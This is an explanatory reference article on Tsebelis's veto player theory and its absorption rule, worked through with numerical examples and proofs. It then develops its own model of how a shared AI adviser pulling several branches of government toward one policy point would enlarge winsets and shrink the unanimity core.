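# Tsebelis's absorption rule when officeholders share an AI adviser

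## What are veto players, and what makes a policy hard to change?

Veto player theory is a way of comparing governments by how hard it is for them to change a policy. The political scientist George Tsebelis set it out in an article, *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), and a book, *Veto Players* (2002). Political scientists had usually sorted governments by form: presidential or parliamentary, one chamber or two, two parties or many. Those labels give little help in comparing the United States, which has a president, two chambers and two weak parties, with Denmark, which has a one-chamber parliament and many strong parties. Tsebelis proposed looking instead at which actors can block a change and how far apart their policy preferences are. This approach groups Italy with the United States, since both have many such actors, and Britain with Greece, since each has one.

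### Who counts

A veto player is an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo, which is the policy that stays in force if nobody agrees on a new one. If a legislature fails to pass a new tax rate, for example, the old rate continues as the status quo.

Tsebelis calls veto players established by a constitution institutional veto players. In the United States these are the President, the House and the Senate. Partisan veto players are the parties in a governing coalition, and their veto often appears in no legal text. In Italy's five-party coalitions of the 1980s, the two biggest members, the Christian Democrats and the Socialists, had enough seats between them to pass laws without their three smaller partners. But a small party that loses too often can resign and force the others to build a new government, so Tsebelis counts each partner. The partisan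 veto had real effects in France, where the Socialists governed with the Communists from 1981 to 1984. The two parties could not agree on policy changes, and the Socialists had to drop the Communists before enacting an austerity programme.

An institution is a veto player only if it can block a policy change, however prestigious it is. Britain's upper chamber does not count because it can only delay a bill. The French president cannot veto an ordinary law, though President Mitterrand did refuse to sign the decrees of a hostile majority. A court can be a veto player too, because where laws must survive constitutional review, it works much like an additional chamber. After the left won power in France in 1981, the Constitutional Council was the only veto player on the side of the old majority. The number of veto players can also vary by subject. When Tsebelis wrote in 1995, more than half of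 German federal laws needed the consent of the upper house.

### Three actors on a line

The theory becomes more exact when policies have positions on a scale. Suppose a government must decide how strictly to regulate an industry, from 0 (no rules) to 100 (the strictest rules anyone has proposed). The status quo is 20. Each actor has an ideal point, the policy it prefers to all others, which is 70 for the President, 60 for the House and 30 for the Senate. Of any two policies, each actor prefers the one nearer to its ideal point.

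That last assumption is standard. Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, uses it to model the American veto. The assumption implies that an actor is indifferent between two policies equally far on either side of its ideal point, and prefers any policy between them to either one. Tsebelis concedes that real legislators may care whether a budget is too high or too low as well as by how much, but holds that this would complicate the analysis without changing its logic.

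The Senate's ideal is 30, so it is indifferent between the status quo of 20 and a policy of 40, which are both ten points away. It will vote for anything in between. The same arithmetic gives the other two ranges.

| Actor | Ideal point | Distance from status quo (20) | Prefers to the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 70 | 50 | everything above 20 |
| House | 60 | 40 | everything between 20 and 100 |
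| Senate | 30 | 10 | everything between 20 and 40 |

The President's range would run to 120, but the scale stops at 100. A new policy needs the approval of all three actors, so it has to fall in all three ranges, which leaves the policies between 20 and 40. This is the winset, the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Its length here is 20. The Senate sets the upper limit, since the President and the House would both accept policies well above 40.

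Suppose instead that the status quo were 50. Any increase would move policy further from the Senate's 30, and any decrease would move it further from the House and the President, so no change can pass. The same holds for every status quo from 30 to 70, because a move in either direction makes at least one actor worse off. These policies form the unanimity core, which Tsebelis calls the Pareto set. With preferences like these, the core is the region that the ideal points span. On a line, it is the stretch between the two outermost actors, and on a plane with three actors, it is the triangle between them.

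The actual status quo of 20 lies outside the core, so it can move. It need not reach the core in one step. If the three adopt 25, the winset then runs from 25 to 35, and a second bill can follow. Once policy reaches any point from 30 upward, it stops. With these ideal points, regulation will end up between 30 and 40, even though two of the three actors want 60 or more.

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, explains the failure of President Clinton's health care plan in the same way. He places the status quo inside the triangle formed by the President, House and Senate. If each chamber were a single person, no change would have been possible. But each chamber has many members who can form different majorities, so small changes could pass, and later did, while the ambitious plan failed.

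The invented example leaves this complication out for now by giving each chamber one ideal point. This is reasonable when policies lie on a single line, because the median member's preference then decides any majority vote between two versions of a bill. The example also leaves out the American rule that two-thirds of both houses can override a president's veto.

### What makes policy stable

Policy stability is the difficulty of significantly changing the status quo. Tsebelis measures it by the size of the winset, the set of policies that can defeat the status quo, and gives four reasons in his 1995 article. The status quo is more exposed when more policies can defeat it. A large winset is also more likely to contain a policy that satisfies an outside constraint. If changing a law takes effort, nobody will bother when the winset is small, because it offers only tiny improvements. Even if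 change takes no effort, a small winset allows only small steps.

Winset size predicts stability better than it predicts change, because a small winset rules out large changes while a large one only permits them. Even a country with a single veto player may keep the same laws for decades.

Three properties of the veto players then determine stability. One is their number. Adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset, because a new veto player can only rule out policies, and it may rule out none. In the example, the President alone would accept anything from 20 to 100. Adding the House leaves that range unchanged, and adding the Senate cuts it to a quarter of its size. The absorption rule, which lets an analyst leave certain veto players out of the count, starts from cases like the House's. The European Union shows the effect of reducing the number of veto players. Until 1987 the member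 governments in the Council of Ministers decided in practice by unanimity, which made each of them a veto player. The Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting, hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. Tsebelis treats this as one collective veto player replacing many. However, it is a single case, and governments that sign such a treaty presumably already want more legislation.

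The distance between veto players also affects how hard a policy is to change. If the Senate's ideal point moves from 30 to 25, further from the other veto players, the winset shrinks from 20 points to 10. If the ideal point moves to 10, the winset is empty because the status quo now lies inside the core.

The last property, cohesion, is how close the members of a collective veto player are to one another in their policy positions. The more scattered a chamber's members are, the more room there is for change, for the same reason as with the health care bill.

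Which of the possible policies wins depends on the agenda setter, the player that chooses the proposal the others must accept or reject. If the House in the example writes the bill and the other two can't amend it, the House will propose something just short of 40, the best it can get past the Senate. Tsebelis finds that the agenda setter is usually the legislature in presidential systems and the government in parliamentary ones.

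### Where the theory came from

In his 2002 book, Tsebelis traces parts of his argument to Montesquieu, James Madison and the Roman historian Livy, and says the book's value lies in its synthesis. The most telling of these precedents is Madison's remark in *Federalist* No. 62 that two chambers are less likely to combine for bad ends the more they differ.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had explained why in "The Bicameral Legislature", a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine nine voters, three each from Labor, Property and Trade. In one house, each interest elects its own representative, while in the other, each constituency contains one voter from each interest. If the Labor and Property representatives in the first house want a law that would harm Trade, they still need the votes of two members of the second house. If either of those members needed a Trade voter's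 support to win the seat, the law will fail unless Trade gains from it too. Two houses that each decide by simple majority can therefore produce almost the same result as a rule requiring every interest to consent.

How much protection a second house gives depends on how different it is from the first. With a single house, a bare majority of voters in a bare majority of districts, about a quarter of the electorate, can trade votes and win. Grofman, Brunell and Feld (2012), in *Towards a theory of bicameralism*, restate the two-house case as a formula. If the houses have unrelated constituencies, a winning coalition needs 7/16 of voters (a quarter for each house, less the 1/16 overlap). If the constituencies are identical, a quarter is enough. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that there was "little excuse" for a second house unless its basis of representation differed significantly from the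 first.

The other main forerunner is *The Core of the Constitution* (Hammond and Miller 1987), a study of which provisions of the US Constitution produce stable policy. Hammond and Miller showed that a second chamber and an executive veto both tend to make policy more stable, that the legislature's power to override the veto tends to make it less stable, and that the combination is still likely to produce stable policy. Tsebelis cites their article, but in a review of his 2002 book for the Independent Institute, Michael Munger complained that Tsebelis followed Buchanan and Tullock without citing them and ignored an earlier model of agenda setting by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal. Munger still thought the book important, chiefly because it allowed comparison between democracies and dictatorships.

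### Whether stability is a good thing

Tsebelis declines to call policy stability good or bad. Observers who like the status quo will like stability, and those who dislike it will want a system that can act quickly. Tsebelis calls this a tautology and is surprised how often people ignore it. Someone living under the old French monarchy or apartheid South Africa would find quick change attractive, but might want the slowest possible government once civil rights are in place.

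In *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (2013), published in The American Interest, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama complains of "vetocracy": too many American actors can stop a decision, so electoral majorities cannot get the government to solve problems. He contrasts months of committee bargaining over the budget in Congress with the process in Britain, where the House of Commons usually approves the government's budget in one vote within a week or two. He blames the combination of checks and balances with polarised parties, as the theory would predict, since the number of veto players and the distance between them both shrink the winset. But he uses "veto" more loosely than Tsebelis does. One of his main cases is the dredging of Oakland's harbour, which the port planned in the 1970s and which agencies and lawsuits held up until 1994. Few of those who delayed it were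 veto players in the strict sense of having to approve a new law.

Many economists instead see an advantage in policies that are hard to change. A government that can rewrite its rules at any time cannot convincingly promise to leave them alone, and people who invest under those rules have to allow for that. Tsebelis traces this concern with credible commitment to a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. He also cites Witold Henisz, who found higher growth and investment where the political system could not change the economic rules. Munger goes further and treats stability as a protection of liberty.

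That last step is weaker than it looks. As Stephenson (2013) points out in *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?*, vetoes protect whatever policy already exists, including heavy regulation. He also doubts that more vetoes always make policy more moderate. A faction that briefly controls every branch knows that its opponents will need every branch to undo its work, so it has less reason to hold back. Suppose one election puts all three actors in the example at 90, and they move policy there. If the next election returns only the Senate to 30, the core runs from 30 to 90 and the policy stays at 90. Stephenson's argument is a formal model, and he doesn't claim that this effect usually dominates, but it is a good reason not to confuse stable policy with moderate policy.

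Both camps agree that the positions of the veto players matter, and both mostly treat those positions as set by elections, parties and constituencies, but advice can change them too. The President at 70, the House at 60 and the Senate at 30 might each consult their own advisers, as officeholders have always done. What happens to the winset, and to the policies now safe from change, if all three consult the same AI system instead?

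## What does the absorption rule say, and why does it hold?

The answer depends on which of the three constrain policy, and in the example only the Senate and the President do. The House's ideal point, at 60, lies between the Senate's at 30 and the President's at 70, so removing the House's veto does not change the winset, whatever the status quo.

| Status quo | President (70) prefers | Senate (30) prefers | Both prefer | House (60) prefers |
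|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | above 20 | 20 to 40 | 20 to 40 | 20 to 100 |
| 50 | 50 to 90 | 10 to 50 | nothing | 50 to 70 |
| 80 | 60 to 80 | below 80 | 60 to 80 | 40 to 80 |
| 100 | 40 to 100 | below 100 | 40 to 100 | 20 to 100 |

The House still has a veto, since no bill becomes law without its vote, but on this issue it accepts anything the President and the Senate would both accept. Tsebelis says the President and the Senate "absorb" the House, which leaves those two as the effective veto players.

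The absorption rule holds because an actor who prefers the nearer of two policies will support an increase only if its ideal point lies above the midpoint between the status quo and the proposal. A proposal to go from 20 to 36 has its midpoint at 28. The Senate's ideal point is 30, so it votes yes, and so must anyone with a higher ideal point. Likewise, if the President supports a cut, everyone with a lower ideal point must support it too. Any change that both of these outermost players support therefore has the support of everyone between them.

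### From identical chambers to the general rule

In his 1995 article, Tsebelis originally applied the rule only to institutions with identical party composition, which he counted as one veto player. He had in mind countries such as Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, where the upper chamber had come to duplicate the lower. He always counted parties separately. He thought near-identical parties were too rare to worry about, because two parties that agree on some issues will stress their differences on others to win votes. Under this version, the House at 60 still counts as a veto player because its position differs from the Senate's and the President's.

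Tsebelis's 2000 article in *Governance* drops the requirement that players have identical preferences. He starts with three parties on a line and shows that if the outer two have vetoes, giving one to the party between them changes nothing, and neither does adding any number of players there. He then extends the result to any number of policy issues, showing that a veto player whose ideal point lies in the unanimity core of the others has no effect on the winset. In a footnote, he acknowledges that the 1995 rule would not have absorbed a player in the middle.

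Jochem (2003), in *Veto Players or Veto Points?*, and Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, report that the 2002 book keeps the general form. The 1995 rule is a special case of it. The core of a single player is its own ideal point, so one player alone can absorb only a player who has the same ideal point.

### The proof with two issues

The meaning of "between" is obvious on a line, but with two issues it takes an argument, which Tsebelis credits to Macartan Humphreys. Suppose the government must set both the strictness of the rules and the budget for enforcing them, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The Senate wants strictness 20 and budget 20, the President 80 and 20, and the House 50 and 80. On a map with strictness running across and budget running up, these three points form a triangle, which is their unanimity core. Now add a constitutional court that must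 approve every law and whose ideal point, strictness 50 and budget 40, is inside the triangle. Could the court ever block a change that the other three all want?

Assume that it could, so that all three prefer some policy X to the status quo (SQ) while the court prefers SQ.

1. Draw a straight line from SQ to X and mark its midpoint.
2. Draw a second line through the midpoint, perpendicular to the first. Every point on X's side of this second line is nearer to X, and every point on the other side is nearer to SQ.
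3. The Senate, the President and the House all prefer X, so their ideal points all lie on X's side.
4. If all three corners of a triangle lie on one side of a straight line, so does the rest of the triangle.
5. The court prefers SQ, so its ideal point lies on the other side of the line, and therefore outside the triangle.

But the court started inside the triangle, so the assumption was false and the court can't block anything the other three agree on.

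For instance, a proposal might raise the enforcement budget from 0 to 30 and leave strictness at 50. The perpendicular is then the horizontal line at a budget of 15. The Senate, the President and the House all want at least 20, so they all vote yes. A court would object only if it wanted less than 15, and the triangle contains no such point. With three or more issues, the perpendicular line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart, and the argument stays the same.

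The converse also holds. If a new player lies outside the core, some straight line separates it from all the other players. If SQ is on the new player's side and X is its mirror image across that line, everyone except the new player prefers X to SQ, and the new player vetoes the change. So a new player leaves the winset unchanged for every possible status quo if and only if it lies in the core of the others. This two-way version is known as the quasi-equivalence rule.

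The words "every possible status quo" matter, because a player's veto can have no effect at some status quos even though the player isn't absorbed. On the earlier single scale, the House at 60 and the Senate at 30 have a core that runs from 30 to 60, so the President at 70 is outside it. With the status quo at 20, adding the President's veto changes nothing, because the Senate already rejects everything above 40. But with the status quo at 65, the House and Senate would both accept a cut to 57, which the President would veto. An observer who had only seen years of low status quos might wrongly conclude that the President's veto was redundant.

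With more than one issue, it is also easy to mistake a player who is moderate on each for an absorbed one. Suppose the court wants strictness 25 and a budget of 70. Each number lies between the highest and lowest demands of the other three players, but the court's position on the map lies outside their triangle, because none of them wants loose rules together with a large budget. If the status quo were strictness 20 and a budget of 60, the President, the House and the Senate would all prefer strictness 40 and a budget of 50, but the court would refuse.

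### What the proof takes for granted

Step 2 assumes that everyone judges policies by plain distance on the map. Ganghof points out that this is a strong assumption, because it gives every issue equal weight and rules out side payments, but that without it very little could be said in general about the effect of veto players. If everyone cared twice as much about the budget as about other issues, one could stretch that axis and the proof would still hold. The proof can fail when players weigh the issues differently from one another.

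Suppose the court is back at strictness 50 and budget 40, well inside the triangle, but cares only about the budget. If the current policy is strictness 0 and budget 40, the other three would all prefer strictness 20 and budget 35. The court blocks the change because it already has exactly the budget it wants. This case is realistic, since many institutions care much more about one part of a bill than the rest.

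The absorption rule also leaves out time. Tsebelis acknowledges that it can't accommodate a conclusion from his own book with Jeannette Money, *Bicameralism* (1997), that a second chamber affects legislation even when its party composition is identical to the first's and it can only delay bills. A lower house in a hurry will make concessions to get its bill through, and the House of Lords has killed bills by holding them up until an election. The 2000 article sets this impatience aside, and Jochem notes that the 2002 book likewise assumes that dealing with another veto player takes no time or effort. The rule therefore establishes that an absorbed player doesn't change which policies can pass, but such a player may well change how long they take or whether anyone tries to pass them.

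Players may also veto for reasons unrelated to policy. Jochem recounts an example from Ganghof's work on German taxation, in which the Liberals, the junior party in a centre-right government, blocked a compromise with the opposition Social Democrats. The policy differences could have been overcome, but the Liberals saw a chance to improve their standing with voters, so the parties' ideal points would not have predicted the veto.

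### Counting effective veto players

Tsebelis turns the rule into a procedure with three steps:

1. List the institutions whose agreement the constitution requires.
2. Where a stable party majority controls an institution, replace the institution with the parties that make up the majority.
3. Drop every player that the others absorb.

In a system with a parliament of five equal parties and a president with a veto, the first step counts two veto players, the parliament and the president. If three of the parties form a lasting coalition, the second step replaces the parliament with those three parties, making four players in total. The third step removes the president if the president's ideal point lies within the coalition's core.

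In France, the president can block the government's decrees, called ordinances, but not ordinary laws. When the president and the parliamentary majority are on the same side, the majority absorbs the president, and it makes no political difference whether a measure is an ordinance or a law. The choice matters a great deal when they are on opposite sides, as when President Mitterrand refused to sign the ordinances of a right-wing majority and the majority passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws. In Tsebelis's terms, the majority changed procedure to get rid of a veto player, which it would have had no reason to do if the president had been on its side.

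The United States is a harder case, and Tsebelis changed his mind about it. In his 1995 article, he argued that after the 1992 election, when Democrats held the presidency and both chambers, the three institutions agreed on enough issues to count as one veto player. He cited early successes such as the family leave law as a sign that deadlock had ended. By 2000 he had concluded that the United States always has three veto players. If American parties were united and disciplined, there would be one veto player when a party held all three institutions and two when it held two of them. But members of Congress form different majorities on different bills, so the second step has no stable majority to apply to. The distances between the three veto players vary over time, and in 1993–94 they were, in his words, "close together (but not identical)".

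The later count looks better because it fits his explanation of why President Clinton's health care plan failed. That explanation requires a status quo caught between three separate positions. But the later count leaves out the filibuster, the Senate rule that lets a large minority block a vote. Ending a filibuster takes three-fifths of the Senate, so most major bills need some votes from the opposition party, which can block them even when the other party holds all three institutions.

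Germany shows how much the count can depend on where the analyst places a party. The 1995 article puts the Free Democrats between the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats, and counts three veto players whenever the Free Democrats govern with one of the large parties while the other controls the upper chamber. The general rule should then absorb the Free Democrats and leave two. According to Jochem, Tsebelis's data set still records three, perhaps because the parties don't line up in that order on every issue. Jochem objects that three may be too few, because coalitions in the German states, which control the upper chamber, vary so much that a government may have to bargain with more than one opposition party.

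Jochem quotes the 2002 book as finding that the political veto players absorb constitutional courts "most of the time." He objects that courts hardly belong in the model, since they act only when someone brings a case and rule on constitutional principles rather than their own policy wishes. He grants that there is a grey area, though, and the French Constitutional Council after 1981 falls in it. If the Council was a veto player, it was not absorbed, because it sided with the majority that had just lost power.

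### Number and distance

A player is absorbed only if it is inside the core, but a player just outside it has only a small effect on policy. Suppose the House moves from 60 to 28, two points below the Senate. With the status quo at 20, the House now accepts nothing above 36, so the winset shrinks from 20 points to 16. The Senate is now in the middle, and the House and the President absorb it, so there are still two effective veto players.

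On a single issue, there are never more than two effective veto players, because the two at the ends absorb the rest. The count falls to one only if everyone has exactly the same ideal point. With two issues the count can be higher, and it can rise for trivial reasons. If the court moves from the middle of the triangle to strictness 50 and budget 19, just below the bottom edge, the number of effective veto players rises from three to four. Yet if the status quo is strictness 50 and no budget, the largest budget increase everyone would accept falls only from 40 to 38.

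So the number of veto players is a poor guide to stability unless one also knows how far apart they are. If the status quo is 20, five players at 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 will all accept any policy from 20 to 76, with the player at 48 setting the upper limit. Two players at 30 and 70 will together accept nothing above 40, so the system with five vetoes is much easier to move.

Tsebelis counts two partisan veto players in France's deadlocked coalition of Socialists and Communists, and two in the right-wing governments before it, whose parties had similar policies. His later work on labour laws in Europe accordingly uses the policy distance between veto players to explain how many significant laws governments pass.

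Changes in distance can therefore matter a great deal even when the number of effective veto players stays the same. If the House is back at 60 and the Senate moves from 30 to 45, still well short of the other two, the House remains absorbed and there are still two effective veto players. But with the status quo at 20, the winset grows from 20 points to 50.

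## What happens to the winset when one adviser pulls every branch toward the same point?

Moving the Senate toward the other two players made policy easier to change, and a shared adviser could move all three at once. The model below is this reference's own. It takes its definitions from Tsebelis, who did not write about AI advice, and adds one rule for how advice changes an officeholder's ideal point:

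new position = (1 − w) × old position + w × a

Here a is the policy the adviser recommends, and the weight w is the fraction of the distance to a that the officeholder's preferred policy moves. At w = 0 the advice has no effect, and at w = 1 the officeholder wants what the adviser recommends.

An officeholder's ideal point can move this way without any change in values, because it is a view about which policy is best, and such views depend partly on facts. A President who wants a strictness of 70 to prevent accidents may come to prefer 60 after reading an estimate that the last ten points would prevent very few. Whether AI advice really moves officeholders' ideal points closer together is an empirical question for a later section. The model shows what would follow if it did.

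### Three officeholders, one adviser

Suppose the adviser's point is 50 and everyone gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The President moves from 70 to 60, the House from 60 to 55 and the Senate from 30 to 40. With the status quo at 20, the Senate is now 20 points from current policy instead of 10, so it will accept anything up to 60. The President and the House would both accept points beyond 60. The winset therefore runs from 20 to 60, twice its old length, while the core shrinks from 30–70 to 40–60.

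| Weight (w) | President | House | Senate | Winset from 20 | Length of winset | Core | Effective veto players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 | 30 | 20 to 40 | 20 | 30 to 70 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 65 | 57.5 | 35 | 20 to 50 | 30 | 35 to 65 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 55 | 40 | 20 to 60 | 40 | 40 to 60 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 55 | 52.5 | 45 | 20 to 70 | 50 | 45 to 55 | 2 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 to 80 | 60 | 50 only | 1 |

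Each 0.1 increase in the weight adds four points to the winset and removes four from the core. As the weight rises, the House becomes less willing to accept strict rules, and its upper limit falls from 100 to 90 at a weight of 0.5. This does not shrink the winset, because the Senate's limit is the binding one, and it has risen.

Laws that nobody could change before also become open to change. A status quo of 35 used to be safe because it lay inside the core. At a weight of 0.25 it is still safe, because the Senate's ideal point is exactly 35. At 0.5 the Senate's ideal point is 40, and all three players prefer anything between 35 and 45 to the current law. At that weight, every policy from 30 to just below 40, and from just above 60 to 70, can be changed. A status quo of 50 stays safe at every weight because the advice pulls everyone toward it.

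Convergence enlarges the winset and shrinks the core, which makes policy less stable. Policy stability refers to how hard laws are to change, so it can fall even as agreement between the branches makes the government look stable. Disagreement between veto players protects whatever law is in force, and that protection weakens as they converge. Tsebelis expects policy stability to make governments less stable, because a coalition that cannot change policy when circumstances demand it is likely to fall. By that reasoning, a shared adviser could help governments last longer while making laws easier to replace.

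### Why the winset cannot shrink if the adviser is inside the core

Whatever the numbers, if the adviser's point lies in the old core, the new winset contains all of the old one for every status quo. The proof uses only the absorption rule and the fact that adding a veto player never enlarges a winset.

1. Start with the old players and their core, as they stood before the advice.
2. The advice moves each player along the straight line from the old position to the adviser's point. Both ends of that line lie in the core. The core has no dents or holes, so the rest of the line lies in it too, and so does every new position.
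3. Imagine that the old players and the advised players all hold vetoes together, which makes six in the example. The old players absorb the advised ones, so the winset is what it was before the advice.
4. Now take away the old players' vetoes, which cannot shrink the winset.
5. The advised players remain, and their winset contains the old one.

Every new position lies in the old core, so the region that the new positions span does too. The core can therefore shrink or stay the same, but it cannot gain new points.

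The proof works for any number of players and issues, and the players can give the advice different weights. It also works without the formula, as long as the advice leaves every officeholder inside the old core, even if the advice differs from one branch to the next. The proof assumes that everyone judges policies by plain distance, because the absorption rule assumes this.

Tsebelis's 1995 article shows a special case of this. When two players must agree, the winset cannot grow if one of them moves away from the other "along the same line". Conversely, it cannot shrink if one player moves along that line toward a partner who stays put, which is what happens in the model when the adviser's point coincides with one player's ideal point. The line condition matters because two players can also come closer together when both move toward the status quo, and then the winset can shrink.

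*Veto players in presidential regimes* (Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga, 2009) provides a looser check by simulating 5,000 presidential systems. For each system, the simulation placed the parties and the status quo at random on a 50-by-50 grid of policies, made the president the leader of one party, and generated a constitution with its own veto and decree rules. It measured the winset as the share of the 2,500 policies that could defeat the status quo.

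Greater distance between legislators could have made the winset larger or smaller. A scattered chamber is less cohesive, which makes change easier, but its legislators are also more likely to surround the status quo, which prevents change. In the simulation, the second effect was stronger. With other factors held constant, when legislators were on average ten grid steps closer together, the winset was larger by about 5% of the whole policy space. The simulation measured distance between individual legislators, not between branches, and it can only show what the theory's assumptions imply. Still, it suggests that the effect holds under messier rules than the example's.

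### What passes once the winset is larger

Which policy passes still depends on the agenda setter. If the House sets the agenda, it could get a policy just short of 40 without the advice. With the advice at a weight of 0.5, it gets 55, its new ideal point. Policy moves 35 points instead of about 20, even though the House now wants slightly less regulation.

The gain is greater still if the House bargains badly. Miller compares a sincere legislature, which passes its favourite bill whether or not the executive will sign it, with a strategic one, which trims the bill until the executive will sign. The same distinction applies to the House and Senate. Without the adviser, a sincere House at 60 would pass 60, the Senate would reject it, and policy would stay at 20, although all three players prefer any policy between 20 and 40 to 20. Once the adviser's weight passes 0.4, the House's favourite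 bill lies inside the winset and passes as written, so some laws would change merely because nobody had to compromise.

Who sets the agenda also matters more as the adviser gains influence, up to a middling level, and then matters less. Tsebelis argues that agenda setting matters little when policy is very stable, because the agenda setter has few policies to choose from. In the example without advice, the Senate would propose 30 and the President just under 40, a difference of about 10 points. At a weight of 0.5, they would propose 40 and just under 60, a difference of about 20. Beyond that weight the difference shrinks, because each player can already pass its favourite policy and the favourites keep converging. At a weight of 0.75 the proposals are 45 and 55, and at full weight everyone proposes 50.

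The shrinking core also reduces the discretion of courts and agencies, even if they never consult the adviser. Legislators can overrule a court's reading of an ordinary statute, though not of the constitution, by passing a new law. Tsebelis points out that they will fail if the reading lies in the unanimity core, because at least one veto player will reject any replacement. The court can therefore choose any reading within the core.

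Suppose the regulatory law is vague and a court reads it as requiring a strictness of 35. Without the advice, no new law would override that reading. At a weight of 0.5, the President, the House and the Senate would all vote to replace it with something a little stricter. The range of readings the court can adopt without being overridden falls from 40 points to 20, and to a single point at full weight. Tsebelis explains the large role of American courts partly by the difficulty of passing laws with many veto players, so a shared adviser would weaken one source of the courts' influence.

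### The distances shrink but the count does not

If all players give the advice the same weight, and that weight is less than 1, no player becomes newly absorbed. The formula shrinks the whole map proportionally toward the adviser's point, so a player at a corner stays at a corner.

At a weight of 0.99, the President is at 50.2, the House at 50.1 and the Senate at 49.8. The House is still in the middle, and the number of effective veto players is still two. But the winset now runs from 20 to 79.6, almost three times its original length. An analyst who counted only effective veto players would have recorded no change up to this point. At full weight, the count drops to one and the winset grows by the last 0.4 of a point. The three vetoes then work like a single decision-maker, so policy would follow the adviser's point if that point moved, as it might when the developer updates the system.

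The core shrinks faster with two issues than with one. If the adviser's point on the earlier map is at strictness 50 and enforcement budget 40, inside the triangle, a weight of 0.5 moves the Senate from strictness 20 and budget 20 to 35 and 30, the President from 80 and 20 to 65 and 30, and the House from 50 and 80 to 50 and 60. Each side of the triangle halves, so its area falls to a quarter, from 1,800 square points to 450. In general, if every branch gives the adviser the same weight w, the core's area shrinks to (1 − w)² of its original size.

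The winset grows correspondingly fast. Suppose the status quo is strictness 50 with no enforcement budget. If strictness stays the same, the largest budget all three players would accept rises from 40 to 60. They will also accept many more packages that change both strictness and budget, so the winset's area grows from about 330 square points to about 1,590, nearly a fivefold increase, compared with a doubling on the line for the same weight.

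The number of effective veto players can change when officeholders give the advice unequal weights. The constitutional court at strictness 50 and budget 19 was a fourth effective veto player because it was just below the edge of the triangle formed by the other three. If all four give the advice a weight of 0.5, the court's budget position rises to 29.5 and the edge rises to 30, so the court still counts. If only the court takes the advice, a weight of 0.1 raises its budget position to 21.1, which is inside the triangle, so the other three absorb it.

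### When the adviser's point lies outside the core

So far the adviser's point has been among the officeholders' own positions. Suppose instead that the advice is cautious and always pulls toward the status quo, so that a is 20. At a weight of 0.5 the President moves to 45, the House to 40 and the Senate to 25. This halves the distances between them, as an adviser at 50 did. But the Senate is now only five points from the status quo and will accept nothing above 30, so the winset is half the size it was without the adviser.

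If the adviser's point is 10, the Senate's preferred policy moves to 20, which is the current policy, so the Senate rejects every change. The President, at 40, and the House, at 35, still want much stricter rules but can't get them. A cautious shared adviser can therefore prevent any policy change while bringing the branches closer together.

In the next table, the weight stays at 0.5 while the adviser's point varies, and the status quo is either 20 (lax) or 80 (strict).

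| Adviser's point (a) | New core | Winset from 20 | Winset from 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 30 to 70 | 20 to 40 | 60 to 80 |
| 10 | 20 to 40 | nothing | 0 to 80 |
| 20 | 25 to 45 | 20 to 30 | 10 to 80 |
| 30 | 30 to 50 | 20 to 40 | 20 to 80 |
| 50 | 40 to 60 | 20 to 60 | 40 to 80 |
| 70 | 50 to 70 | 20 to 80 | 60 to 80 |
| 90 | 60 to 80 | 20 to 100 | nothing |

If the adviser's point is anywhere from 30 to 70, inside the old core, neither winset is ever shorter than it was without advice. Outside that range, one winset gets much longer and the other shrinks or disappears. An adviser at 10 makes lax rules impossible to tighten and strict rules very easy to dismantle, and an adviser at 90 does the reverse.

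This trade-off is unavoidable when the weights are equal. If the adviser's point lies outside the old core, the player already furthest in that direction moves further and leaves the core. By the converse of the absorption rule, for some status quo, a change that used to pass will now fail.

However, giving the adviser more influence can also make policy easier to change. With the adviser at 10 and the status quo at 20, the winset at first contains only stricter rules. It shrinks as the adviser's weight rises, vanishes at 0.5, and stays empty until about 0.83, when even the President wants no more than 20. Above that, all three want looser rules, so policy can move down. At full weight, they will accept anything between 0 and 20.

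Tsebelis's account of the status quo explains why caution has this effect. If even one veto player is close to the current policy, only small changes are possible. Large changes become possible when all the veto players are far from it in the same direction. A cautious adviser brings the players closer to one another, which makes change easier, but also closer to the status quo, which makes change harder. In the example, the second effect is stronger.

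Simulations of presidential systems support the same conclusion. Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga used their results to predict the size of the winset for four kinds of presidency, combining strong or weak constitutional powers with strong or weak party support. For a president with an ordinary veto and a united party holding 60% of the seats, the predicted winset covered 8% of the policy space when the president stood 10 grid steps from the status quo, and 72% at 40 steps. In all four kinds, going from 10 to 40 steps changed the prediction by between 56 and 63 percentage points. At a given distance, the predictions for the four kinds never differed by more than 20 points.

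So the distance between the branches isn't enough to predict the effect of shared advice. The gap between the outermost players falls from 40 points to 20 whether the adviser is at 10 or at 50. A researcher with data only on the gap would expect policy at 20 to become easier to change in both cases and would be wrong in one of them.

### When some branches listen more than others

Real officeholders are unlikely to all give the advice the same weight. Suppose the adviser is back at 50, the status quo is at 20, and only one branch uses the system. If that branch is the House, the winset does not change at any weight or any status quo, because the House moves from 60 toward 50 and stays between the other two. If it is the President, the winset does not change at this status quo, though a strict law at 80 becomes easier to relax. If it is the Senate, which sets the limit at this status quo,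 a weight of 0.5 extends the winset to 60, exactly as it did when all three took the advice.

Different weights can also change which branch sets the limit. Suppose the status quo is 80 and many people want looser rules. Without advice, the President, at 70, sets the limit and accepts nothing below 60. Now suppose the President gives the system's advice a weight of 0.8, the Senate 0.5, and the House 0.2.

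| Player | Old position | Weight | New position | Lowest policy it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 70 | 0.8 | 54 | 28 |
| House | 60 | 0.2 | 58 | 36 |
| Senate | 30 | 0.5 | 40 | 0 |

The House, whose veto made no difference before, is now the outermost player because it followed the adviser least. It blocks any cut below 36, and together with the Senate it absorbs the President. The winset has still grown from 20 points to 44, as the proof guarantees for an adviser inside the core.

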